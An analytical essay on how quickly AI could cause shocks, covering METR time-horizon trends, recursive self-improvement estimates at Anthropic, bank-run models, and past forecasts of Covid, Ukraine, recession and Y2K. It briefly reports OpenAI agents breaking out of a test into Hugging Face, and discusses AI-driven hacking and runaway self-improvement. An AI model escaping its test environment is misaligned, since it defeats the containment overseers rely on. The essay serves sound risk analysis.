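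The best-known measurements of such growth in AI come from METR. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a system with a 50% time horizon of one hour should succeed half the time on software tasks that take a human expert an hour. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In January, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, and every 89 days since 2024.

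The choice between those two rates matters more than the exact level at which danger begins. A system at one sixty-fourth of that level reaches it in about eighteen months if it doubles every three months, and in three and a half years if it doubles every seven. If the danger instead begins at eight times the assumed level, a system that doubles every four months reaches it only a year later.

By July 2026 at the faster rate, or February 2027 at the slower one, AI systems would have even odds of completing a software task that takes an expert forty hours. These dates assume a starting point of 12 hours in February 2026, which is uncertain. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, so that model may already have passed the forty-hour mark. GPT-5 had reached 3 hours six months earlier, so a result of 5 hours would mean a doubling about every eight months, while 66 hours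 would mean one every six weeks. The interval is so wide because Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the test, leaving METR little basis for an upper limit. METR had also timed humans on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. It now regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable.

Steady growth is less alarming over ninety days than over two years. A capability that doubles every four months grows by about 68% in three months, so it will become dangerous between January and March 2027 only if the dangerous level is less than 68% above its 1 January level. A forecaster who thinks the dangerous level is equally likely to lie anywhere in the next ten doublings should put the chance at 7.5%.

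It could also take much longer, because benchmark tasks are self-contained and easy to check, while real work involves other people and changing goals. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam compares METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google have released on their own staff's use of AI. He finds that the tasks AI completes there are far shorter than the trend predicts. Inside OpenAI, the length of task that AI could complete with an 80% success rate also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the trend predicts. These figures cover only a few months, and Naam uses almost none from Anthropic. The companies also chose what to publish, but the figures come from real work, which the benchmark can only approximate.

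Attackers may need less reliability from AI than employers do. If an AI agent succeeds in one break-in out of ten and can retry with little effort, ten independent attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success. So AI could become dangerous in criminals' hands well before it can replace an office worker. Low success rates also mean small incidents should come before large ones, which gives some warning.

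More figures from inside AI companies would be the most useful evidence on this argument. If the tasks that AI handles reliably inside OpenAI or Google double in length again by the end of March, steady exponential growth applies to messy work too. If their length stops growing while benchmark scores keep climbing, Naam is probably right that the famous charts are misleading.

### Runs that begin because people expect them

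Some crises need no new capability. The economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig published the standard model of a bank run in 1983. In a small example of it, a hundred people each deposit $100 in a bank, which lends out the whole $10,000. The loans pay back double after two years, but only the original sum if the bank calls them in early. The bank promises $125 to anyone who withdraws early, and those who wait share whatever is left.

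Suppose that 20 depositors need their money early. They take $2,500, the remaining $7,500 doubles to $15,000, and the other 80 receive $187.50 each, so anyone who can wait does better by waiting. But if 60 withdraw early, only $2,500 is left to double, and the 40 who waited get $125 each, the same as they would have got by withdrawing early. If more than 60 withdraw early, waiting is worse, and after 80 withdrawals the bank is empty. A depositor who expects most of the others to withdraw early should do so too, even though the bank's loans are sound.

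The model has two stable outcomes, a calm one and a run. Any event that makes depositors expect a run can start one, including a false rumour. The bank's accounts therefore show whether it is vulnerable, but not whether or when a run will occur. Silicon Valley Bank had reported large losses on its bonds for months before customers withdrew $42 billion in a single day in March 2023. Regulators closed it the next morning.

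The same reasoning applies to anyone who lends to a heavily indebted AI fund or data-centre builder and fears that other lenders will call in their loans first. It can also apply to rival governments, because waiting looks dangerous to both sides if each expects the other to strike. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a state could use runaway progress in AI to turn a modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one, and that this prospect could prompt rivals to strike first or threaten to.

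Later economists have disputed how arbitrary the trigger is. In 2005, Itay Goldstein and Ady Pauzner changed the model so that each depositor has slightly different information about the bank's investments. A run then happens only when the investments look bad enough, and the model has one stable outcome instead of two. Most real runs have followed bad news. On this view, rumours are unlikely to do much harm to an AI company with solid finances, and disappointing revenue would be a better warning sign than alarming headlines.

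Neither version of the model supports a warning that a run will come in a particular month. Vulnerability can last for years without a crisis, so the risk is closer to a constant hazard for as long as the vulnerability remains. Over the next few months, the way AI companies borrow would show whether that hazard is changing. It rises if they rely more on loans that lenders can call in or refuse to renew, and falls if they switch to ten-year bonds. A calm quarter is weak evidence of safety by itself, because fragile banks also have calm quarters.

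### Capability that nobody has used yet

Once a company has trained an AI model, it can copy the model in a day to any data centre with room to run it, whereas a new aircraft needs factories and years of production before it affects many people. *Unused capability* is the gap between what existing systems can do and what people use them for, and a large gap could close quickly. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches expert level at AI research, one leading company would have enough computing power to run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, assuming the AI costs about as much to run as today's systems.

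The public cannot see some of the unused capability. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic in autumn 2026 and found three unreleased models whose training had finished between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could see one jump and otherwise steady progress, while the unreleased models made the acceleration much clearer. Outsiders who estimate the present hazard therefore rely on information that is several months old. A company can also cause an accident with a model it has never sold, as happened when the OpenAI agents broke out of a test and into Hugging Face.

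Copying a model is still much easier than putting it to use. Each copy needs computing power, and most firms must change their procedures before it saves them any work. This delay makes a sudden loss of millions of jobs hard to imagine. It protects much less against crime, because hackers don't need compliance approval and can use a new model on the day it appears.

Defenders can also use a new AI tool on the day it becomes available. Chan and colleagues think that attack and defence could keep pace with each other in cybersecurity, where both consist largely of software. They are more worried about biology, where a virus spreads by itself but someone has to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each person. This comparison slightly overstates how quickly cyber defenders can respond, since a hospital may take weeks to install a software fix after receiving it.

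The coming quarter could test whether a large amount of harmful capability is going unused because attackers lack access to it. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that open models, which anyone can download and alter, trail the best closed ones by about four months. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so an open model of similar ability could appear around January 2027. If damaging attacks increase sharply within weeks of its release and investigators trace them to that model, then the unused capability was large. If little changes by the end of March, either it was smaller than people feared or attackers also take time to adopt new models.

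### AI that speeds up AI research

The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would then surely follow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show why it might not. Researchers tend to find the easy ideas first, so each improvement can leave a harder problem behind. The process feeds itself only if better software makes AI so much more useful to researchers that they find a further improvement at least as large. The condition for progress that accelerates without any growth in staff or computing power is:

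r × e × c > 1

Here r is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The term e is the increase in the natural logarithm of research effort when AI models gain one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. The term c is the number of points they gain when software becomes about 2.7 times as efficient.

Cunningham and colleagues set r at 1, because software efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, and c at 6.5. The loop then sustains itself if each point on the index adds about 15% to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so the switch between them would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive. In spring 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive, and its models had gained some 16 points since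 early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero. That works out at 9% a point, or 0.087 as a logarithm:

1 × 0.087 × 6.5 = 0.57

The authors conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, although it seems to be getting stronger. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the true product lower. But r is also uncertain. Chan and colleagues, who include Hinton, fellow AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 from three areas of AI research. If r is 1.9 instead of 1, the product is 1.07, and the loop would already be sustaining itself. Chan and colleagues also judge that AI has not reached that point, but the calculation is too rough to rule it out.

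A loop that cannot sustain itself can still speed up progress substantially. If staff and computing power keep growing at the same rate, a product of 0.57 would eventually raise the pace of progress to 1 ÷ (1 − 0.57), or about 2.3 times what it would be without the loop. So a doubling of the pace does not prove that a runaway has begun. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the reverse case, in which progress becomes self-sustaining before any acceleration is visible.

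#### What has happened at Anthropic

In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude models did about 1% of the company's research and development largely on their own, with only broad human supervision. By August the share was 26%, according to Anthropic figures that Chan and colleagues cite. Yet *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes the company's public risk report from August as saying that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The two figures are compatible, because if 26% of the work took no time and the rest went on as before, the whole would run only about 1.35 times as fast.

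METR then found a larger speed-up. By October, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR said the true figure could be as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate was 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. One explanation for the difference is that earlier scores for Anthropic's models were too low, which would exaggerate the later improvement.

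Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

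Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at which AI doubles the pace of progress. In August the company's position was that it had not yet met this threshold, but on 10 November it told investors that it had, based on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress. It did not claim that any current model had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that according to a document from the previous day, its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, has not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain".

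AI still contributes much less when it works alone. In July, METR tested agents on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Human contributors spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The two best agents gained about 1% and 1.5% with up to $10,000 each, which would buy about 4% at the human rate. Newer models may do better, but at that point researchers with AI assistants were well ahead of AI alone.

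#### How fast the loop could run

Estimates of a full runaway in AI progress assume that AI has already taken over all AI research. In Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden give a chance of about 60% that better software alone would then produce more than three years of AI progress in less than one year. They give a chance of about 20% that it would produce more than ten years of progress in one year. They call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say they don't put much faith in the specific numbers.

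Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and nothing else slowed progress, the pace would increase tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation, so a year's progress at today's pace would take five weeks. They also cite tentative extrapolations in which AI can carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028, so on their figures the fastest progress would come well after March 2027.

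Training time limits how far AI can advance within weeks or months. A large training run can take three months or more, so a successor that a model helped design in January might not be finished before April. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, discuss this delay and think there are possible workarounds. For example, companies can keep improving a model after its main training run. But even if all AI progress became twice as fast, the first quarter of 2027 would bring only six months' worth of progress at the earlier rate. A capability could then pass a dangerous level a few months sooner, but years of progress would not happen within weeks.

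If the rate METR found across all developers rises from 1.4 toward 2 by spring, that would suggest the acceleration is real and has spread beyond one company. If Anthropic's own rate falls once its newest models are public, that would suggest the autumn figure was partly noise. An agent beating human contributors in the speed contest at the same cost would also be informative.

### The case for gradual change

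Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made the best-known case against sudden change in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades. They distinguish three stages: the invention of new AI methods, the development of useful products, and the slower adaptation of people and organisations to those products. Fast progress in the laboratory affects the economy only after it has passed through the later two stages, each of which limits how quickly change can happen.

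The essay's main historical example is the electric motor. Factory owners gained little at first from replacing a steam engine with an electric one. The large gains came after they rebuilt their factories around many small motors and reorganised the work, which took nearly forty years. The essay also describes a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals and gave doctors many false alarms. Such failures make cautious institutions more cautious. Where mistakes can kill, developers also have to collect evidence from real-world use, which limits how fast they can move.

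A shortage of computing power could also slow AI research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside its final training runs. Even a million AI researchers would have to share the same chips. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that better software alone could not cause explosive AI progress. Nobody outside the companies knows whether experiments have to grow this way. METR expected no major bottleneck in the next twelve months, but Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR changed its mind about this several times and has little confidence in the conclusion.

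Politics can also slow AI development. Local opposition helped to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Even if the research loop does produce runaway progress, that progress may be limited to tasks that a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. Cunningham and colleagues consider such a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one, and it could leave most of the economy largely unchanged.

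The argument for gradual change is strongest for jobs and output, because those can't change much until employers do. It is weaker for harms that don't require anyone's cooperation. Slow adaptation protects workers, but it can leave a hospital's network exposed to a cyberattack. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that software developers can use the same tools as attackers to find flaws first, as they have with earlier bug-finding programs. This works where companies fix flaws quickly, but many don't. Their argument also gives little reason to dismiss the risk of a run on AI investments, which slow adoption would make more likely.

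A quiet first quarter of 2027 would fit the essay's view, but it would also fit most others, including those of people who expect an explosion in 2028. Evidence against the essay's view would have to come from institutions that normally change slowly. If several large hospital groups or banks handed whole departments to AI by the end of March, with regulators' approval, the speed limits in the essay would look much less plausible. A record-breaking cyberattack would be weaker evidence against those limits, since the attackers would not need to wait for any institution to change.

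## Earlier warnings of imminent shocks outside AI

Nobody can yet check the arguments for sudden or gradual change from AI, but we can check similar arguments about earlier shocks against what happened. Forecasters had to judge exponential growth before Covid-19 spread worldwide, and a government's intentions before Russia invaded Ukraine. When they predicted a US recession for 2023, which did not happen, they had to judge how long higher interest rates take to hurt an economy. Forecasters often published a probability and a deadline, so we can find the step where their reasoning failed.

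### Covid-19 in February 2020

People who warn about AI often compare the present with February 2020, when the new coronavirus still seemed to be mainly China's problem. On 28 January, Good Judgment Open's *How many total cases of Wuhan coronavirus (2019-nCoV) will have been reported* (2020) asked forecasters to predict the World Health Organization's case count for 20 March. The count was then 2,798, and the highest option was "more than 200,000". On 20 February, superforecasters gave that option a 3% chance, according to Slate Star Codex's *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* (2020). The count passed 200,000 on 19 March.

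It is tempting to conclude that they ignored exponential growth, but the numbers suggest a different mistake. On 20 February the WHO had counted about 75,000 cases in China, where the outbreak was slowing, and only about 1,100 elsewhere. The total 29 days later depended almost entirely on how fast those 1,100 multiplied:

doubling every six days: 75,000 + 1,100 × 2^(29/6) = about 106,000  
doubling every four days: 75,000 + 1,100 × 2^(29/4) = about 242,000

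Early estimates from Wuhan put the doubling time at six or seven days. A forecaster who trusted them and calculated correctly would have expected a total of around 100,000. Time reports that in early February Good Judgment, the company that organises the superforecasters, predicted between 100,000 and 200,000. That was a reasonable best guess, and the count overtook it by only a day. But giving anything higher only a 3% chance required near certainty that cases would take more than about four and a quarter days to double. The 1,100 cases could not justify that much confidence, because more than half came from one cruise ship.

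The superforecasters were also slow to change their minds. The Winton Centre's *New blog* notes that two weeks later they saw no reason to revise the 3%. On 13 March they still put the chance of more than 200,000 cases at only 13%, according to Eurasia Group's *Superforecaster Fridays* (2020). That page lists 125,288 cases on 12 March, about 7,000 more than the day before, and calculates that the total would reach around 190,000 by the deadline "at this rate". But some 81,000 of those cases were in China, where the count had almost stopped rising. GovInsider's *Gradually, then suddenly* put the doubling time elsewhere at about four days as of 7 March. At that rate, the other 44,000 cases would double twice in eight days, bringing the total to almost 260,000. Counting the two groups separately would have revealed the growth that the combined total mostly obscured.

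Some researchers had identified the danger much earlier. On 25 January, Imperial College London estimated that each infected person would infect 2.6 others (Windows on Theory, 2020). If each round of infection takes a week, cases double about every five days, fast enough for a worldwide epidemic unless people change their behaviour. That rate still gives only about 136,000 cases by 20 March. The reported count grew faster partly because countries began to test people they had previously missed. Ziff and Ziff (2020), in *Fractal kinetics of COVID-19 pandemic*, drew the opposite conclusion from the Chinese data, arguing on 17 February that growth had stopped being exponential. This described China under lockdown fairly well but was a poor guide to countries without a lockdown.

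The journalist Kelsey Piper wrote on 6 February that a nightmare pandemic was unlikely but still possible, and later urged readers to stock up. Slate Star Codex argues that people like her didn't necessarily think the pandemic was more likely than the experts did, but took a small probability more seriously. This is plausible, though the post doesn't include any record of the probabilities they held.

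A forecasting question's answer options can also show what its writers consider extreme. On 21 February, Good Judgment Open's *How many fatalities caused by the Wuhan coronavirus (COVID-19)* (2020) asked about deaths by 1 June, with "more than 5,500" as the highest option. Deaths worldwide had passed 5,500 by 15 March, and the WHO's count on 1 June was around 370,000.

### Ukraine in early 2022

The United States warned of a Russian invasion of Ukraine early and in unusual detail. In December 2021, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will Russia invade Ukraine by December 31, 2022?* (2021) cited an American intelligence report that Russia planned to attack with 175,000 troops as soon as early 2022. On 11 February 2022, the US national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that an attack could begin any day. Metaculus' *Ukraine Conflict* (2022) shows that the site's probability of an invasion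 during 2022 rose from 35% on 12 December 2021 to 52% on 18 January, 65% on 12 February and 89% on 22 February. Russia invaded on 24 February.

If the daily risk were constant, a 35% chance of a Russian invasion between 12 December 2021 and the end of 2022 would mean only about an 8% chance by 24 February. But Astral Codex Ten points out that Russia couldn't keep so many troops at the border indefinitely. It had to use them or send them home, so most of the year's risk fell in the first few months. The troops were evidence about timing as well as likelihood, whereas an argument that Russia wanted to control Ukraine would have applied equally to any year since 2014.

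Other forecasting sites were slower. Manifold, where people bet play money, gave a 36% chance on 14 February, when Metaculus was at about 65%. Insight Prediction, where people bet real money, was at 78% on the eve of the war. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 3/21/22* (2022) quotes the Insight Prediction founder's apology: "They were right and we were wrong." That is too harsh, since 78% is a good forecast for something that happened. Ukrainians were much more sceptical. In a poll three days before the attack, only 35% believed it would come, according to *Predicting a global catastrophe*.

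Many specialists were sceptical too. Timofeev (2022), writing in the Moscow Times, says that they correctly foresaw how much a war would harm Russia but wrongly concluded that Russia would not start one. The strategist Edward Luttwak similarly was right that Russia had too few troops to conquer Ukraine easily, but wrong that it wouldn't try, which he predicted because "Putin is not a fool". A forecaster who infers "they won't do it" from "this would be a mistake" is assuming that the decision-maker expects the same consequences, and that assumption needs its own evidence.

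People who correctly predicted the invasion tended to be wrong about what followed. US officials reportedly told members of Congress in early February that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours, but Russia never took the city. On the first day of the war, forecasters on Metaculus gave as much as a 90% chance that Kyiv would fall by 1 April. They cut this to 69% within days as Ukrainian resistance became clear, and the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022) reports that their estimate dropped from 14% to 2% between 14 and 21 March.

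For example, the political commentator Richard Hanania gave the invasion a 65% chance on 2 February, when Metaculus forecasters gave it 49%. He then expected Ukraine's defence to collapse as the Afghan government's had in Kabul six months earlier. He later wrote that he had overlooked a closer comparison, the fighting in the Donbas region, where Ukraine had held its own since 2014. He could learn a lot from satellite pictures of troops about whether Russia would attack, but almost nothing about whether Ukrainians would fight. The Metaculus forecasters deserve credit for quickly revising their estimate for Kyiv. But a good record of predicting whether a crisis will begin is little evidence that someone can predict how it will unfold.

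### The recession that did not come

In October 2022, US inflation was close to its highest level in four decades and the Federal Reserve was raising interest rates quickly. Bloomberg's *Forecast for Recession Within Year Hits 100%* (2022) reported that a model by Anna Wong and Eliza Winger of Bloomberg Economics put the chance of a US recession by October 2023 at 100%, up from 65% in the previous update. A separate survey of 42 economists gave a 60% chance.

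The economy grew in 2023 and unemployment stayed low, according to Axios' *Why everyone was so wrong about the 2023 economy* (2023). The recession didn't arrive late either. In August 2026, the latest entry on the standard list of US recessions, kept by the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), was still the one of early 2020. The survey's 60% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.36 for this outcome, and the miss could have been bad luck. The model's 100% forecast gets a 1, the worst possible score, and bad luck can't explain that miss because the model left no chance of avoiding a recession.

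The model's other results should have raised doubts at the time. It gave a 25% chance of a recession within ten months and 73% within eleven. If these figures belong on one curve with the 100%, an economy that had avoided recession for ten months had a 64% chance of entering one in the eleventh month, and was certain to enter one in the twelfth if it had not already done so. That is very precise timing for an event almost a year away. By comparison, the 2020 recession ended in April of that year, and the NBER did not announce this until fifteen months later, in its *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement July 19, 2021* (2021).

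Past data could hardly have justified such confidence. The model used 13 indicators, and the United States has had only 12 recessions since the Second World War. With so few events, it is easy to find a combination of indicators that fits all of them but fails to predict the next one. One indicator was the yield curve, which compares interest rates on short-term and long-term government debt. Short-term rates had risen above long-term ones before earlier recessions. Econlib (2025) counts the absence of a recession in 2023 or 2024 against this supposedly infallible signal.

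In December 2023, Wong looked back at the forecast in Odd Lots' *This Is Why We Didn’t Have a Recession in 2023* (2023). She said that her team made a forecast only when three different approaches agreed. But all three relied on how the economy had responded to higher rates in the past, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it looked. She tentatively explained that the forecast was wrong because companies had locked in low rates before the increases and households had paid down debt during the pandemic, which made the economy less sensitive to rates.

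A simpler explanation, from Axios, is that economic predictions mostly describe the present. Forecasters were gloomy at the end of 2022, when shares were down almost 20% and inflation was above 6%. According to Good Judgment, superforecasters gave a US recession an 18% chance in January 2020, when conditions were good, and had raised that only to 36% by March, when the recession began.

### How often economists see recessions coming

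Economists more often miss recessions than predict ones that don't happen, so the false alarm of 2022 was unusual. The most systematic evidence comes from Prakash Loungani of the IMF, who has studied recession forecasts for more than two decades. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) compared private economists' average growth forecast for each country with the outcome, covering 63 countries between 1992 and 2014. It defined a recession as a year in which output fell, and 153 of the 1,306 country-years were recessions.

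| Date of forecast | Recessions forecast, out of 153 | False alarms, out of 1,153 other years |
|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 8 |
| October of the year before | 14 | 18 |
| April of the same year | 84 | 27 |
| October of the same year | 118 | 33 |

Even in October of the recession year, the average forecast was still for growth in 35 cases. The IMF's forecasters did about as well as private ones. The five recessions that private economists had forecast by April of the previous year all came during or after the 2008 financial crisis, and they had missed all 70 before it. A later count covering more countries looks even worse. The economist Andrew Brigden found that by the spring of a recession year, the IMF was projecting fewer than a quarter of the slumps that happened (BNN Bloomberg, 2019). His count included tiny economies such as Nauru, which are probably harder to forecast.

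Part of this failure comes from economists publishing a single average forecast. An economist who sees a 30% chance that output falls by 2% and a 70% chance that it grows by 3% would forecast growth of 1.5%. The study would record no recession forecast, even though a 30% chance is more than twice the usual rate. But this explains only some of the misses. In April of the year before a recession, forecasts averaged about 3% growth, very close to those for ordinary years, so economists had seen hardly any extra risk.

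An and colleagues consider two explanations for why forecasters miss recessions. Forecasters may lack the information, or they may have little incentive to predict a recession, because a false alarm could hurt their reputation more than a correct call would help it. Economists also underestimate booms, which carry less stigma to predict, so An and colleagues lean toward a lack of information. Forecasters also revised their forecasts in small steps in the same direction. A forecast that has already moved down three months in a row should probably have moved further the first time.

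### The year 2000 computer fault

In the early decades of computing, memory was so expensive that programmers stored years as two digits. They expected others to replace the software long before 2000, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*. Much of it was still in use in the 1990s, and a system that read "00" as 1900 could miscalculate a pension or reject a valid payment card. Unusually, people knew the exact date of the possible shock years in advance, but they disagreed about its size. FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report* (1999) quotes the committee's chairman, Senator Robert Bennett, who said in June 1998 that he didn't know whether the fault would be "a bump in the road" or cause a major worldwide recession. He gave no probability, and almost any outcome would have fitted his warning.

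Governments and companies spent about $300 billion preparing for Y2K, according to an estimate in The Conversation. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) put the cost at nearly £400 billion, about twice as much. Only minor problems occurred on 1 January 2000. Bennett's committee subtitled its final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), "Crisis Averted". In *The Y2K scare* (2005), the Australian economist John Quiggin judged most of the spending "unproductive or, at least, misdirected".

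Two natural tests supported Quiggin. In *An echo of Y2K* (Crooked Timber, 2009), he notes that many organisations began their 2000 financial year in April or July 1999, well before they had finished their repairs, and that none had serious trouble. Countries and firms that had largely ignored the problem, of which South Korea and Russia are the usual examples, also fared about as well as those that had spent heavily.

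Defenders of the repairs answered both points. Financial years matter mainly to accounting software, so a quiet July 1999 was little evidence about power stations or telephone exchanges. The CFO argued that less prepared countries depended less on computers and were more used to coping with breakdowns. They could also install fixes that others had already paid for. Some failures may also have gone unreported. According to Deseret News, Bennett told the Senate that many people abroad were too embarrassed to mention theirs.

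These replies work better for Russia than for South Korea, which was already highly computerised. They also don't explain why small businesses and schools in rich countries had so little trouble, though many of them waited to fix whatever broke. Most likely, the repairs prevented many faults in large organisations, but most of those faults would have been a nuisance rather than a disaster. Quiggin observes in *Y2K* that programmers who had fixed real bugs and sceptics who had predicted few critical failures could both feel vindicated. He adds that there was almost no serious peer-reviewed research on the size of the danger or the merits of other responses. A trial that left a random sample of less important systems unrepaired would have settled much of the dispute for a tiny fraction of the cost.

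### What the record leaves out

The following table sorts the cases by whether there was a prominent warning and whether the shock came. The recession counts are for forecasts made in April of the year before.

| | Shock came | Shock did not come |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Invasion of Ukraine; 5 recessions | Fall of Kyiv; US recession of 2023; year 2000 collapse (perhaps prevented); 8 falsely forecast recessions |
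| No warning, or a very low probability | Covid-19 (3%, though some individuals warned); 148 recessions | 1,145 other country-years |

Only the recession study provides cases for the bottom-right cell. People rarely write about years when no one predicted a disaster and none happened, though most years in most countries are like that.

People also forget failed warnings unless they were expensive or absurdly confident. In 2014, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote about a US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention projection that there could be a million Ebola cases by the end of the year. There were about 30,000. She became well known in 2020 for her early advice on Covid-19, but few people remembered the Ebola article. Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, came across it by chance while reading about the Mongol Empire.

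Forgetting failed warnings can badly distort the record. Suppose experts issue 100 warnings and ten come true. If people remember all ten successes but only nine of the 90 failures, warnings will seem to be right more than half the time, when the true rate is 10%. The opposite bias is also possible, since a sceptic who collects famous false alarms will have a list with no successful warnings.

The Ebola projection assumed that nobody would take further measures, but governments then sent money, health workers and soldiers to West Africa. If the projection helped prompt that response, it contributed to its own inaccuracy. Liberia's cases began to fall before most of the American-built treatment centres opened, so the foreign response can't fully explain the decline. Local people had also changed how they cared for the sick and buried the dead.

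When people act on a warning and prevent a shock, a good forecaster can look alarmist. Suppose ten shocks each have a 50% chance of happening if nobody acts and a 10% chance if someone does. If every warning prompts action, about one of the ten shocks will happen. An observer who ignores the effect of that action and expects half of them to happen will conclude that the forecasters exaggerated fivefold, even though their estimates were correct.

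When a predicted shock doesn't happen, the forecaster can claim that the warning prevented it. Forecasters can guard against this by giving two probabilities in advance, one with precautions and one without, as the MIT and Queensland survey of AI risks did. Readers can also check whether anyone took the action that was supposed to prevent the harm. Bloomberg's recession forecast fails this check because the Federal Reserve kept raising rates until July 2023. Like Quiggin, readers can also look at what happened in places where nobody acted.

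A warning can also make itself come true, as when fear that a bank will fail starts a run on it. In July 2022, Wong told Fortune (2022) that worry about the future could lead consumers to spend less and businesses to hire less, causing a "self-fulfilling recession". Fear of a recession was common for more than a year but did not cause one.

These five cases can't show how often warnings come true, because famous, instructive cases are a poor sample. A different five could have produced almost any ratio of hits to false alarms. The recession study can give a rate because it counts every country and year in its data, whether or not a recession occurred. Of the 13 recessions that economists forecast by the previous April, five (38%) occurred, compared with a base rate of 12%. Early recession forecasts were therefore worth taking seriously, even though most were wrong.

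That 38% rests on only 13 forecasts, and many of the outcomes were linked. *There Will Be Growth in the Spring* (Ahir and Loungani, 2014) reports that nearly 50 countries were in recession in 2009 alone. No comparable count seems to exist for public warnings about epidemics or new technologies. Making one for AI would require listing each warning when it appears, before anyone knows whether it will be worth remembering.

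## Warnings about AI with deadlines of months

Nobody has kept such a list for AI, but several famous claims about it had deadlines of months, and most of those deadlines have passed or will pass within weeks. Famous claims are again a poor sample, and scoring them requires the original wording, because newspapers often changed a claim or its deadline when they repeated it.

### "90 percent of the code"

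On 10 March 2025, Dario Amodei said he expected AI to be "writing 90 percent of the code" in "three to six months", and that in twelve months it might be writing "essentially all of the code", according to the transcript in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). The deadline for the first forecast was therefore 10 September 2025 at the latest, and for the second, 10 March 2026.

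Amodei was answering a question about jobs in general, gave programming as his example, and named no company, so he probably meant all code. Fortune (2025) took it that way and added that the change could eliminate thousands of jobs. But Amodei had said that programmers would still decide what to build and whether a design was secure. He expected AI to make them more productive while those tasks remained, and eventually to take over the tasks too, but he gave no date.

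The forecast was wrong as a claim about all code. When the six months were up, The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to grade it, and Claude gave it an F. Claude estimated from industry surveys that AI generated about 40% of all code but only 20% to 25% of the code that went into production. A chatbot's reading of some surveys is weak evidence, but in January 2026 Fortune (2026) still put AI's share of code at most businesses other than Anthropic at about 20% to 40%. The same article gave the deadline as "six to nine months", which makes the miss look smaller than it was.

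Amodei's defenders usually judge the claim by Anthropic alone. By October 2025 he was saying that AI did write 90% of the code there, but Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025) disputed even that. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding tool, said he hadn't written any code himself for more than two months (Nolan, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*, 2026). Because he runs the tool, he is not a typical engineer, even at Anthropic. In June, Anthropic said that Claude had written over 80% of the code merged (accepted into its products and systems) across the company in May 2026. Google's comparable figure for April was 75%.

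So something close to the forecast came true at a leading AI company about eight months after the deadline, though Anthropic's figure doesn't show that the share reached 90%. The difference between 80% and 90% is larger than it looks, because AI writes four lines for every line a person writes at 80%, and nine at 90%.

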